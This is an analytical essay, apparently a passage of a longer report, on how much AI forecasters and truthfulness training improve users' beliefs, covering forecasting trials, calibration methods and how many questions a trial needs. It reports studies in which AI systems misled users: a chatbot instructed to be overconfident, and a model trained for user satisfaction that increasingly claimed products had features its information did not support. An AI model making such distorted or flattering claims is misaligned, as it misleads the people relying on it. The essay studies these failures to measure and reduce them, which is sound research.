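To measure how much an accurate AI forecaster helps its users, researchers have to score the users' forecasts as well as the AI's. On average, people do better with an AI than without one, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

### Advice that was bad on purpose

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) analysed 991 people's November 2023 forecasts of six numbers for the end of that year. Each person had one of three chatbots, assigned at random. One, the good assistant, was GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, instructed to follow superforecasters' methods. The bad assistant was the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar things had happened before. The control group had a much weaker model, instructed not to forecast.

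The table shows the two assistants' errors when the researchers asked them directly, then the average error of the people in each group. Errors are scaled to be comparable across questions, and lower is better.

| Question | Good assistant's own forecast | Bad assistant's own forecast | Control group's error | Error with good assistant | Error with bad assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
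| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights worldwide | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in December | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–rouble exchange rate | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
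| Average | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The good assistant reduced people's error by 24% and the bad one by 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result depends heavily on one question, about the Bitcoin network's hash rate, a measure of its computing power. Many people gave figures that were far too low, and some may have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin. The median forecast was about 100,000 times higher among users of the bad assistant, and much closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the bad one by 29%, but Schoenegger and colleagues decided to run this analysis only after seeing the data.

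Bad advice may have helped because many people had little idea how large these numbers were. A forecast that is 57% too high is very useful to someone who would otherwise be wrong by a factor of 100,000. GPT-4-Turbo couldn't search the internet, but its training data ran to April 2023, so it had better information than anyone who didn't know the recent figures.

The bad assistant may have misled its typical user. When the hash rate is excluded, it reduced the average error from 0.67 to 0.47, but a median-based measure of error rose from 0.15 to 0.28. It probably prevented some wild guesses while making more ordinary ones less accurate. The good assistant lowered both measures, to 0.40 and 0.11.

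The experiment can't separate this explanation from several others. Discussing a question with a capable chatbot may make people think harder regardless of its advice, which is close to what Schoenegger and colleagues suggest. The control group's chatbot was weaker and gave no forecasts, and either difference could have affected the results. Because no group worked without a chatbot, the experiment also can't rule out that the control chatbot made people's forecasts worse.

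The size of the gain is also out of date. An earlier study found that GPT-4's own forecasts were not significantly better than random guessing. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the best AI systems now roughly match superforecasters.

### Copying, confirming and reasoning

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a pilot with 30 live questions from Polymarket. People worked in teams of three, but each entered their own forecasts. Twelve teams had no AI and 14 had one of four language models. Each team answered ten of the questions. Ming then sorted the AI users into three styles according to how they had worked. These are their Brier scores, multiplied by 100:

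| Forecaster | People | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 14.7 | 14.4–15.0 |
| Adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 | 9.7–11.0 |
| Used the model to confirm a guess | 9 | 31.7 | 20.6–42.7 |
| Reasoned with the model | 9 | 3.8 | 3.5–4.1 |
| Models alone (average of four) | – | 5.5 | – |
| Market price | – | 3.5 | – |

On this scale, someone who says 50% every time scores exactly 25, so the people who sought confirmation would have done better, on average, to ignore both the model and their own opinions. They may still have been right more often than not, since someone who claims 90% confidence every time and is right 62% of the time scores about 31. Agreement from a model could produce this kind of overconfidence. But the group had only nine people, so its true average could also be below 25.

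People weren't assigned a style of using AI, so comparing the styles can't show what would happen if someone changed theirs. The nine who reasoned with the model were more curious and intellectually humble than the other AI users, and did better on reasoning tests. Among people without AI, the same traits went with better forecasts. The nine could also have come from as few as three teams, which may have drawn easier questions. If Ming knew people's scores when sorting them, good forecasts may have made their reasoning look better.

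The scores are also surprisingly uniform. The interval for people alone implies that nearly all of them scored within two points of 14.7, even though one 90% forecast for an event that doesn't happen adds 8.1 points to a person's average over ten questions. Ming acknowledges the low variation, and excluded one participant whose Brier score was negative, which is impossible.

Another 30 people used a small model that asked them questions but gave no answers. Those who would otherwise have copied it scored 14.9, no better than people alone. This suggests that the people who scored 10.4 had gained from the model's conclusions rather than from thinking harder. The people who reasoned with the questioning model scored 4.2. If they could do that without the model's answers, a few of the 35 people without AI would probably have come close, but the narrow interval rules that out. Either the questions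 helped these people enormously or something is wrong with the scores.

Much of the models' help may have come from correcting people's bias. A calibrated forecaster would score 3.5, as the market did, on events that each have a 3.6% chance. Someone who said 37% every time would score about 14.7 on those events, as the people forecasting alone did. That person could improve a lot just by learning from a model's answers that dramatic events seldom happen. The chances of the events in the actual questions probably varied more than in this example.

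The safest comparison is between everyone who had AI and everyone who didn't, because Ming assigned teams to those two conditions. The AI users averaged about 13.6, weighted by the sizes of the three groups, compared with 14.7 for people alone. With so few people and such varied results among the AI users, chance could easily produce this gap.

### Analysis without facts, and facts without opinions

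Two trials from 2026 are more informative about why AI helps, because they limited what it could contribute. Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026), in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, showed 348 people pitch videos for two start-ups and asked which would be more successful. Some had a chatbot instructed to list pros and cons using only information from the videos, so it offered almost pure analysis, with no new evidence or forecast.

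With unlimited time, 62% of people without the chatbot and 66% of those with it chose the right start-up. Under time pressure, the figures were 54% and 65%. Neither gain was statistically significant. Across both conditions, the chatbot's users did better by about 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so a useful gain is still possible. But the trial can't establish that the chatbot improved forecasting, because everyone judged the same two companies. The successful one sold a filter bottle, so if the chatbot had merely made people like water filters more than phone chargers, they would have looked like better forecasters. Kanis and colleagues also found that the chatbot's users felt more overloaded with information.

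Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, tested an AI agent that offered facts but no opinion on the result. Groups of four or five baseball fans had four and a half minutes to discuss each of 34 games, and in half of the discussions the agent searched the web and contributed facts. In one discussion, fans doubted San Francisco's pitching until the agent reported that the team's pitcher had been playing well. The group then predicted only a narrow win for Boston, and Boston won by two runs.

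When groups predicted the winner, the agent reduced their error by 25% and raised the share of correct picks from 60% to 76%. This fits the idea that the agent gave people information better than the idea that it removed noise from their judgments, although a fact may also have prompted people to reconsider. When groups predicted whether the total number of runs would be above or below the bookmakers' line, the agent made no clear difference. Schumann and colleagues think the fans knew too little about such bets to use the facts. Another possible reason is that bookmakers set the line using the same public facts, so the agent had little to add.

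The gain on winners is probably too good to be typical. Based on the betting odds, groups with the agent should have picked the winner only 56% of the time. There were only about 17 such games, with several groups forecasting each, so a few lucky results could have had a large effect. The analysis allowed for some games being harder to predict, but not for the agent helping in some games and hurting in others. Most of the researchers also work for Unanimous AI, the company that makes the agent. In a survey afterwards, 77% of participants thought their groups had made their smartest forecasts with the agent.

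In an earlier experiment, an AI seems to have added bias. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to predict Nvidia's share price a month later. Half could then consult ChatGPT, while the others talked to one another. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and their forecasts improved. But everyone was predicting one price on one date, and the more optimistic forecasts might have been more accurate in a better month for Nvidia.

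### Better than the person, worse than the better of the two

Averages over many experiments are less exposed to such accidents. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, covering many tasks besides forecasting. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. This second comparison is demanding, because which of the two is better is known only after the results are in.

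When people were more accurate than the AI, people with the AI did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, people with the AI did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. In one study, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In the same study, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

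Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the pattern is the same with generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with generative AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The performance measures include speed and creative quality, so these figures don't measure how much more accurate AI makes people's beliefs.

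*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) summarises a large field experiment on forecasting retail demand by Revilla and colleagues. Over short horizons with high uncertainty, the AI's forecasts were most accurate when people left them alone. Human adjustments improved them in more stable conditions and over longer horizons. A plausible reason is that people add noise by reacting to random swings in short-term sales, but know about longer-term plans that are missing from the AI's data. In another study the paper cites, AI support made a bakery's forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but lowered its sales.

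In 2023, Chakravorti and colleagues ran markets for betting on whether published findings would replicate. Some markets had only researchers trading, some had only programs trained on past replications, and some had both. For the 15 findings with all three kinds, the final prices give Brier scores of 0.24 for people alone and 0.26 for both the programs alone and the mixture. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and combining people with programs can't help much when neither has useful evidence.

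### How much of the gap do users close?

When an AI is more accurate than a person, the person could match it by copying its answers. The share of this gap that people close varies widely:

| Task and measure | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (correct answers) | 55% | 69% | 73% | 78% |
| Polymarket questions, all AI users (Brier score × 100) | 14.7 | 13.6 | 5.5 | 12% |
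| Polymarket questions, people who adopted the answer | 14.7 | 10.4 | 5.5 | 47% |
| Ranking start-ups, combined by formula (rank correlation) | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 76% |

In the 2024 meta-analysis's experiments where the AI was better than people, people closed roughly 58% of the gap with the AI's help, gaining 0.74 standard deviations and remaining 0.54 short. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment closed essentially none of it. We can't calculate the share for the 2023 trial because the published figures give the assistants' errors and the users' errors on different scales.

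Even the people in Ming's pilot who "adopted the model's answer" closed only about half of the gap. They scored 10.4, worse than the weakest of the four models (7.1), so they can't simply have copied the forecasts Ming recorded. They may have asked their questions differently and got different answers, or changed the answers before entering them.

The human and the AI in the last row of the table did not talk to each other. In the contest in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, researchers combined the rankings made by the best human and the best AI model after both had finished. They call the result an "augmentation trap", meaning that when an AI is much more accurate than a person, adding the person's judgment mostly adds noise.

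People who are as accurate as the AI have more to contribute, but none of these trials tested superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI. The company has a commercial interest in this idea, but the idea is reasonable if superforecasters and AI make different enough errors.

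## Would a more truthful AI make its users' beliefs more accurate?

An AI system can forecast well and still mislead its users if what it tells them differs from what its evidence supports. Many researchers want to prevent this by making AI systems more truthful. That would improve the beliefs of users who would otherwise be misled. But it wouldn't improve the system's forecasts, and for events that are still open, the irreducible error would remain.

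### The claim

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposes standards of truthfulness for AI systems that would be more precise than the laws and social norms against human lying. One expected benefit is to "public epistemics", meaning how well a society forms its beliefs. The paper distinguishes a truthful system, which avoids stating falsehoods, from an honest one, which avoids stating what it doesn't believe but will still say false things when its beliefs are mistaken. Calibration is separate from both truthfulness and honesty.

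The research organisation Forethought has since made related proposals. Its essay *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) distinguishes making AI systems better at finding things out from improving how they communicate. For communication, it proposes norms that make it easy for AI systems to spread true information and harder for them to persuade people of falsehoods. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes tools that would add context to misleading content anywhere online and highlight sentences that are persuasive but misleading. In an interview with Stanford University (2025), the computer scientist James Zou said that AI "needs to recognize and acknowledge false beliefs and misconceptions", and that even the most recent models fell well short.

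Zou was talking about beliefs already known to be false. The claim that a truthful AI would improve beliefs about events nobody can look up yet goes further.

### Three ways to make a system more truthful

A truthfulness intervention is a change to an AI system meant to make its statements, and the confidence they express, match the evidence it has. Developers can train a system to avoid stating falsehoods, to avoid flattery, or to express confidence that matches its accuracy.

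The simplest training against falsehood gives the system a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this encourages guessing. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Forecasts of uncertain events also contain few statements that this training can penalize as false. For example, a system that gives a bill a 70% chance of passing hasn't said anything false if the bill fails.

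Training an AI not to flatter users stops its answers from depending on what they want to hear, but its answers to users who have expressed no opinion can remain unchanged.

For stated confidence, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani and colleagues, subtracts a proper score from the reward for a correct answer. With the Brier score, a system that states confidence q earns

1 − (1 − q)² if its answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

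If an answer has probability p of being right, the system maximizes its average reward by stating a confidence of p, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the best strategy is to choose the answer most likely to be right and state its actual probability of being right.

The proof that this method produces both accuracy and calibration covers only some proper scores. With the logarithmic score, an answer that has a 20% chance of being right earns −0.30 on average, even if the system states its confidence correctly. A nonsense answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns zero, so the system would earn more by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong.

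Training a model on proper scores can improve its predictions as well as how it expresses them, because part of the reward is for being right. When Turtel and colleagues rewarded copies of a language model for their forecasts of real events, the forecasts themselves improved. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* calls for a comparison between training on proper scores and recalibrating a model's answers afterwards, using the same model, data and computing budget. This would help show how much of the benefit comes from each.

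### The most that honesty can add

Let p be the probability that the evidence supports, m the system's own probability, and c the probability that its statement conveys to the user. The distortion is d = c − m. A user who adopts c has an avoidable error of

(c − p)² = (m − p)² + d² + 2d(m − p)

Complete honesty makes d zero and leaves (m − p)², the system's own error. If the distortion is unrelated to that error, the last term averages to zero. Honesty then improves the user's expected Brier score by the average of d², which is the most that truthfulness training can achieve.

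DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, gives an example of a system that is calibrated internally but doesn't show it. The system is 70% confident in each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, but it states every answer without qualification. A reader who takes each answer as certain has a Brier score of 0.30. If the system had said it was 70% sure, the reader's score would have been 0.21. The improvement of 0.09 is the square of the 30-point gap between 70% confidence and certainty. To get below 0.21, the system would have to know more about the answers.

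Real distortions can be larger. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from March 2025 in which journalists asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Someone who took every answer as certain would have had a Brier score of 0.67, while someone who knew the success rate could have scored 0.22.

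Honesty can also make a user's belief less accurate. Suppose the evidence supports 80%, and an underconfident system puts the chance at 70% but tells the user 80%. An honest version would say 70%, which would add 0.01 to the user's error. The last term in the equation covers such cases, where the exaggeration happens to cancel the system's mistake.

Most users move only part of the way towards advice, so they absorb only part of any distortion in it. If a user's own errors are unrelated to the distortion, a user who gives the advice a weight of 39% (the average in advice experiments) absorbs only about 15% of the squared distortion (0.39²).

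Flattery doesn't fit this assumption, because it shifts the answer towards the user's error. Suppose a user is 85% sure of an event whose probability is 70%, and the system has estimated that probability correctly. If the system flatters the user by answering 85%, the user stays at 85%. If it gives 70% and the user moves 39% of the way, they end up at about 79%, which removes 63% of their avoidable error.

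### Settled facts and open events

Even a complete correction is worth much less when the event is still open. Here are the expected Brier scores of someone who starts out 85% sure:

| What the user is 85% sure of | Before | After full correction | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event with a 70% chance | 0.2325 | 0.2100 | 0.0225 |
| A settled falsehood | 0.7225 | 0 | 0.7225 |
| Settled statements, 70% of them true | 0.2325 | 0 | 0.2325 |

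Correcting the settled falsehood improves the score about 32 times as much as correcting the forecast. The logarithmic score gives a ratio of about 26, so the choice of score matters little here.

The ratio of 32 is somewhat unfair to forecasting, because it is based on a belief already known to be wrong. In the last row, the user is 85% sure and right 70% of the time in both cases. Correcting them on settled facts still reduces their error about ten times as much as correcting them on open events. The difference is the 0.21 of error that is irreducible for an open event. For a settled fact, that error comes only from the user's ignorance, and anyone who knows the answer can remove it.

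Results on settled facts don't carry over to open events. If a truthful chatbot halves people's errors on trivia, we can infer very little from that about how much it would improve their forecasts of an election, because most of the errors it corrected may be of a kind it couldn't correct in a forecast. Nearly all the experiments on truthfulness so far use settled questions.

### Scoring a model by its readers' forecasts

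In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band, Li and colleagues trained a language model directly for its effect on readers' forecasts. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text enables a reader to make calibrated forecasts. By this definition, a model can be calibrated for one reader but not for another who interprets its words differently.

Their training has two stages. In the first, the model writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and a second model summarises them, expressing more confidence in claims that appear more often. For example, if 90% of the paragraphs name the band Alt-J as the answer and 5% name Blur, the summary should reflect those proportions. The researchers then train the first model to write such summaries itself. In the second stage, a program acting as the reader takes the model's paragraph and assigns probabilities to possible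 answers to a related question. The model's reward is based on the logarithm of the probability that the program assigns to the correct answer.

Band and colleagues trained one version of Llama 2 7B, a small and now old model, for linguistic calibration on trivia questions, and another only for correctness on the same questions. Readers of the linguistically calibrated version were much better calibrated, and their answers were about as accurate or more so. This held for human readers on trivia and for simulated readers on science exams and biomedical questions, which were not part of the training.

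GPT-4 was far more accurate than the small model, but its readers were only about as well calibrated as the small model's. A model can therefore convey the right amount of confidence without being very accurate. In one test, the researchers asked for a biography of Rory Byrne, a designer of Formula One cars. The version trained for correctness stated a birth year and a list of jobs as facts. The calibrated version gave a 75% chance that he had been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". Byrne is South African, so the calibrated version gave readers reason to doubt its answer but did not give them the correct one.

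Every question had a known answer, and the researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew. This makes the experiment a good test of whether the text conveys the right confidence, but it can't measure how much the text would add for someone with their own evidence and opinions.

Band and colleagues also measured success by calibration error rather than a proper score, because readers sometimes gave the correct answer a probability of zero, which ruled out the logarithmic score. A model could achieve a low calibration error by giving its average success rate as its confidence in every answer, but the researchers checked for this and found that their model expressed a wide range of confidence.

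### What readers think the model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well models convey their confidence to people. They asked three models, all now old, to answer questions and explain their answers. People then read each explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Only the researchers could see the probability that the model assigned to its answer.

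The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the readers' confidence did. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75–78% of the time, and the readers' confidence was higher for it 59–60% of the time. Chance would give 50%. The models' explanations therefore left out much of the information in their internal confidence, or readers failed to notice it.

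Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that model training could be partly responsible, since people who rate answers tend to prefer long, detailed ones.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. When the researchers looked only at cases where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence, readers' confidence was better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better. The study was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

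The readers did not choose more correct answers, though. With one model, people answered 51% of multiple-choice questions correctly after seeing the model's answer, and the model got 52%. When people rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Readers could tell when to be doubtful if the wording matched the model's confidence, but most of them had no better answer. Their probabilities still improved, which makes their beliefs more accurate even if they pick the same answer.

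Hedges help only if they are based on something that predicts accuracy. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, added rules for expressing doubt to a very small language model without changing the model. When the rules used the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, its confident statements were more likely to be wrong than its hedged ones. Rules based on whether the model gave the same answer when asked several times did better. The test covered only 60 facts and had no human readers.

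Readers also interpret the same hedge very differently. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people use and understand the word "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. If a system uses "possible" for a 42% chance and a reader takes it to mean 89%, the misunderstanding adds 0.22 to the reader's expected error, about ten times what the user who was 85% sure could gain from a full correction. People also take "possible" to mean a higher chance when the outcome is worse, for example deafness rather than insomnia. Stating a number avoids much of this confusion, although some readers have trouble with percentages.

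### A correct AI that people only half follow

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested how the tone and detail of an AI's response affect what people believe. The 304 participants judged factual claims and controversial opinions on a slider from 0% to 100%, before and after reading an AI's response. The researchers varied the number of facts and sources in the response and whether its tone was hedged, neutral or very confident. The AI was always right about the factual claims.

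With advice from a perfectly truthful AI, people judged 80.0% of factual claims correctly, up from 63.3%. They would have reached 100% by copying the AI, so they closed only 46% of the gap, even though the questions had definite answers. The AI gave them no information about its reliability, and they sometimes misread whether its advice supported or opposed a claim.

The neutral tone moved people's beliefs the most, by an average of 15.6 points towards the AI's position across both kinds of claim. The very confident tone moved them 13.2 points and the hedged tone 10.6. More detail also moved beliefs further. Since the AI was always right about the facts, the hedged tone probably left people's factual beliefs less accurate than the other tones did. A calibrated system would hedge mainly when it was likely to be wrong, and we can't tell from this experiment how much that would help.

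The share of people who agreed with the AI rose almost as much on opinions (15.2 percentage points) as on facts (16.7), even though the researchers had the AI oppose each person's opinion half of the time. How far a response moves people is therefore a poor measure of how much it improves their beliefs.

### When training rewards satisfaction

Truthfulness training could remove a great deal of distortion from a system that developers have trained mainly to please its users. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated shop, where an AI assistant helped a shopper who wanted a product with a particular feature. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature in a third of cases and lacked it in another third. In the rest, the assistant had no information about whether it did.

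Before training for user satisfaction, one of the models (Llama-3-8b) claimed that the product had the feature in 12% of cases where its information showed the opposite and 21% of cases where it had no information either way. After the training, these figures rose to 68% and 85%. The strength of the link between the facts and the model's claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The model's internal probabilities seem to have changed little, so the training mostly affected its statements.

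These figures are enough to calculate what the claims were worth to a shopper. Suppose the shopper wants to know whether the assistant's information shows that the product has the feature. The expected Brier scores are:

| Assistant | Shopper who knows how often such claims are true | Shopper who believes every claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Before training for satisfaction | 0.118 | 0.151 |
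| After training for satisfaction | 0.206 | 0.515 |

Training for satisfaction made the model's claims 84% less valuable to a well-informed shopper. It left a trusting shopper far worse off than one with no assistant, who says 33% every time. Training that restored the link between the model's claims and its information would bring the lost value back.

This is close to the best case for truthfulness, because the feature is a settled fact, the assistant has information about it that the shopper lacks, and the training created a large distortion. Liang and colleagues used small models and a situation designed to encourage distortion, so commercial assistants may distort much less.

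### Experiments with a hidden text

People also cite debate experiments as evidence for truthful AI. In these experiments, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person judges which one is right. In a common design, the question is about a story that the debaters can read, but the judge sees only the passages they quote.

The debaters have read a story that contains the answer, and the judge has not. Each quotation gives the judge new evidence, which would help even a perfect reasoner. So if the judge does better after the debate than before it, that doesn't by itself show that good arguments lead people to the truth. The same applies to the simulated shop, with product details in place of the story.

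To test whether debaters can help a judge by processing the same information better, researchers would have to give the judge plenty of time to read the whole story first, then see whether the debate still helped. In a 2024 essay, Forethought calls for experiments on which arguments help people reach the truth when answers are hard to check. Those experiments would need this design to apply to forecasting, because no hidden text contains the result of next year's election.

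The results with hidden texts still apply to forecasts by users who haven't read the polls, court filings or company accounts. For these users, a system that has read the documents is in the same position as the debaters.

### In defence of truthful AI

Most people's forecasts are much less accurate than the available evidence allows. The estimates from the forecasting tournaments imply that an ideal advisor could remove roughly half of an untrained forecaster's expected error without adding new evidence. The user who was 85% sure of a 70% event was already a fairly good forecaster, and people whose estimates are further off have much more to gain.

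AI systems process information better than such people, and the best ones now forecast about as well as superforecasters. Users benefit from this only if the systems report their conclusions truthfully. As AI forecasts improve, a distorted report loses more useful information, so training systems to be truthful should become more valuable, even though it doesn't improve the forecasts themselves. This training may also lead users to give good advice more of the weight it deserves, although they would need some way to know that a system was truthful.

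Users also benefit from learning that a question is open. Someone who is 95% sure of an event that has a 50% chance of happening has an expected Brier score of 0.4525. An advisor who says "nobody knows" can reduce that to 0.25 if the person moves to 50%. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to check information when an AI said it wasn't sure. Admitting uncertainty can therefore lead users to evidence that the AI didn't have.

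Small corrections can change decisions too. Suppose a traveller is 85% sure that a meeting will go ahead, but the real chance is 70%. A refundable ticket costs 10 more than an ordinary one, but the traveller would lose 40 on an ordinary ticket if the meeting were cancelled. The refundable ticket is therefore worth buying if the chance of cancellation is above 25%. The traveller puts it at 15% and buys the ordinary ticket. If they knew it was 30%, they would buy the refundable one and save 2 per trip on average. Many corrections won't change a decision, but people make so many decisions that the savings add up.

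A distortion can also do more harm to a group than to any of its members. Suppose an AI system raises the forecasts of 1,000 people by 5 percentage points each, and their other errors are independent and typically about 20 points. Removing the distortion would reduce each person's avoidable error by only 6%, but it would reduce the avoidable error of their average forecast by 98%, because averaging already cancels nearly all of the other errors.

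## What would show that an AI improves beliefs?

An AI improves its users' beliefs about uncertain events if their probabilities score better with its help than they would have without it. A trial can test this directly. Participants give a probability for each of many uncertain events, a randomly chosen half of the participants consult the AI, and then everyone answers again. Once the outcomes are known, the researchers score all the answers. The hard parts are choosing what to compare the AI's users with and asking about enough events.

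### Probabilities rather than choices

Looking at records of what users did after an AI advised them would be cheaper, but their choices alone may not reveal whether the user or the AI knew more. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) proves this for decisions where people see only the result of the option they took.

In one example, a safe option always pays 2 and a risky option pays either 1 or 3. A decision-maker chooses the option they think is better, and an adviser recommends the one they think is better. A third of the time, both pick the safe option. Another third of the time, the decision-maker chooses the safe option but the adviser recommends the risky one. In the remaining third, both pick the risky option, which pays 3 in 80% of those cases.

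This record is consistent with either the adviser or the decision-maker knowing more. The risks that the decision-maker declined against advice would have succeeded 80% of the time in the first case, but only 40% of the time in the second. Nobody sees how those risks would have turned out, so more data of the same kind can't show who knows more.

Babichenko also considers an adviser and a decision-maker who each care only about appearing better informed. If they choose at the same time, a scoring system can identify the one who knows more, but it can give the decision-maker a reason to choose badly. If one reacts to the other's choice, no scoring system works in general, though one does when the adviser goes first and the choice is between a safe option and a risky one. The problem disappears when both also forecast the result of the option taken, because the better-informed one will have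 the lower squared error in the long run. A trial therefore needs probabilities from the AI and from its users, before and after the advice.

### Five comparisons

Users may improve on their first answers for reasons that have little to do with the AI's knowledge or truthfulness. Each of these comparisons rules out one of them:

| Compare the AI's users with | Explanation this rules out |
|---|---|
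| People who make a second guess without the AI | Thinking again was enough |
| The base rate | Users learned only how often such events happen |
| Their own first answers, recalibrated | Users only corrected a general over- or underconfidence |
| A market price that users can see | The AI repeated a public forecast |
| Users of the same AI without the truthfulness change | The AI would have helped as much anyway |

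The people making a second guess should answer at the same times as the AI's users, so that both groups can read the same news.

The base rate and the recalibration formula have to come from earlier questions, because the outcomes of the current ones aren't known yet. Both can be hard to beat. An AI that improved the score of untrained individuals in the IARPA tournaments from 0.21 to 0.15 might have taught them only the base rate.

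Comparing an AI with the market can change how good it looks, since most entries on ForecastBench's leaderboard did no better than someone who copied the market price. Alur and colleagues warn that access to prices can hide how well a system would forecast where no market exists. A trial should therefore test users both with and without the market price. The AI should forecast without it, since Tiwari and colleagues found that showing models the outside forecast halved what they could add.

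To test a truthfulness intervention, researchers should randomly assign users to the AI with or without the intervention and keep everything else the same, including the search tools and the length of the answers. Length needs to match because it can affect readers' confidence by itself.

An AI that fails some of these comparisons can still be useful. Someone who would never have looked up a base rate benefits from hearing it from an AI, even though a table of past frequencies would have helped just as much.

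### How many questions a trial needs

Suppose again that each event has a 70% chance and that advice moves users from 80% to 70%. The gain on a question is the Brier score of the old answer minus that of the new one:

| Outcome | Chance | Score for 80% | Score for 70% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| Event doesn't happen | 30% | 0.64 | 0.49 | +0.15 |

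The average gain is 0.7 × (−0.05) + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.01. Its variance on a single question is

0.7 × (−0.05 − 0.01)² + 0.3 × (0.15 − 0.01)² = 0.0084

so the standard deviation is about 0.092, nine times the gain. MacKay gives a general formula for this variance, 4p(1 − p) times the squared distance between the two forecasts, which produces the same figure.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number of independent questions needed to detect a gain:

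n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gain² = 7.85 × 0.0084 / 0.0001 ≈ 660

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a gain of this size. With a little over 200 questions, the better forecaster would be ahead 95% of the time, but the difference would be statistically significant less than 40% of the time.

Researchers planning a trial don't know p, but MacKay notes that 4p(1 − p) is never more than 1. They can therefore use 1 instead, which raises the number of questions needed to about 785. They should also score both answers on the same questions, as Miller recommends. If two groups answered different sets of questions, each group would need about 8,600, because the effects of chance in the outcomes would no longer largely cancel out.

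The number rises quickly as the correction gets smaller:

| Advice moves users to 70% from | Average gain | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0400 | 165 |
| 85% | 0.0225 | 290 |
| 80% | 0.0100 | 660 |
| 75% | 0.0025 | 2,640 |
| 72% | 0.0004 | 16,500 |

The last row is realistic for a truthfulness intervention. If it removes a 5-point exaggeration and users give the AI's advice a weight of 39%, their final beliefs change by only about 2 points. Improvements over a market or crowd forecast are also hard to detect. In a separate test on 1,173 later questions, Tiwari and colleagues measured a gain of 0.0023 (95% interval −0.0004 to 0.0049). With that much noise, a trial would need about 3,300 questions to have 80% power to detect a gain of that size.

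All these figures assume that the questions are independent. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large. The test's 9,622 questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. Forecasting questions about the same election or war can be related in the same way.

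### Why more participants don't replace questions

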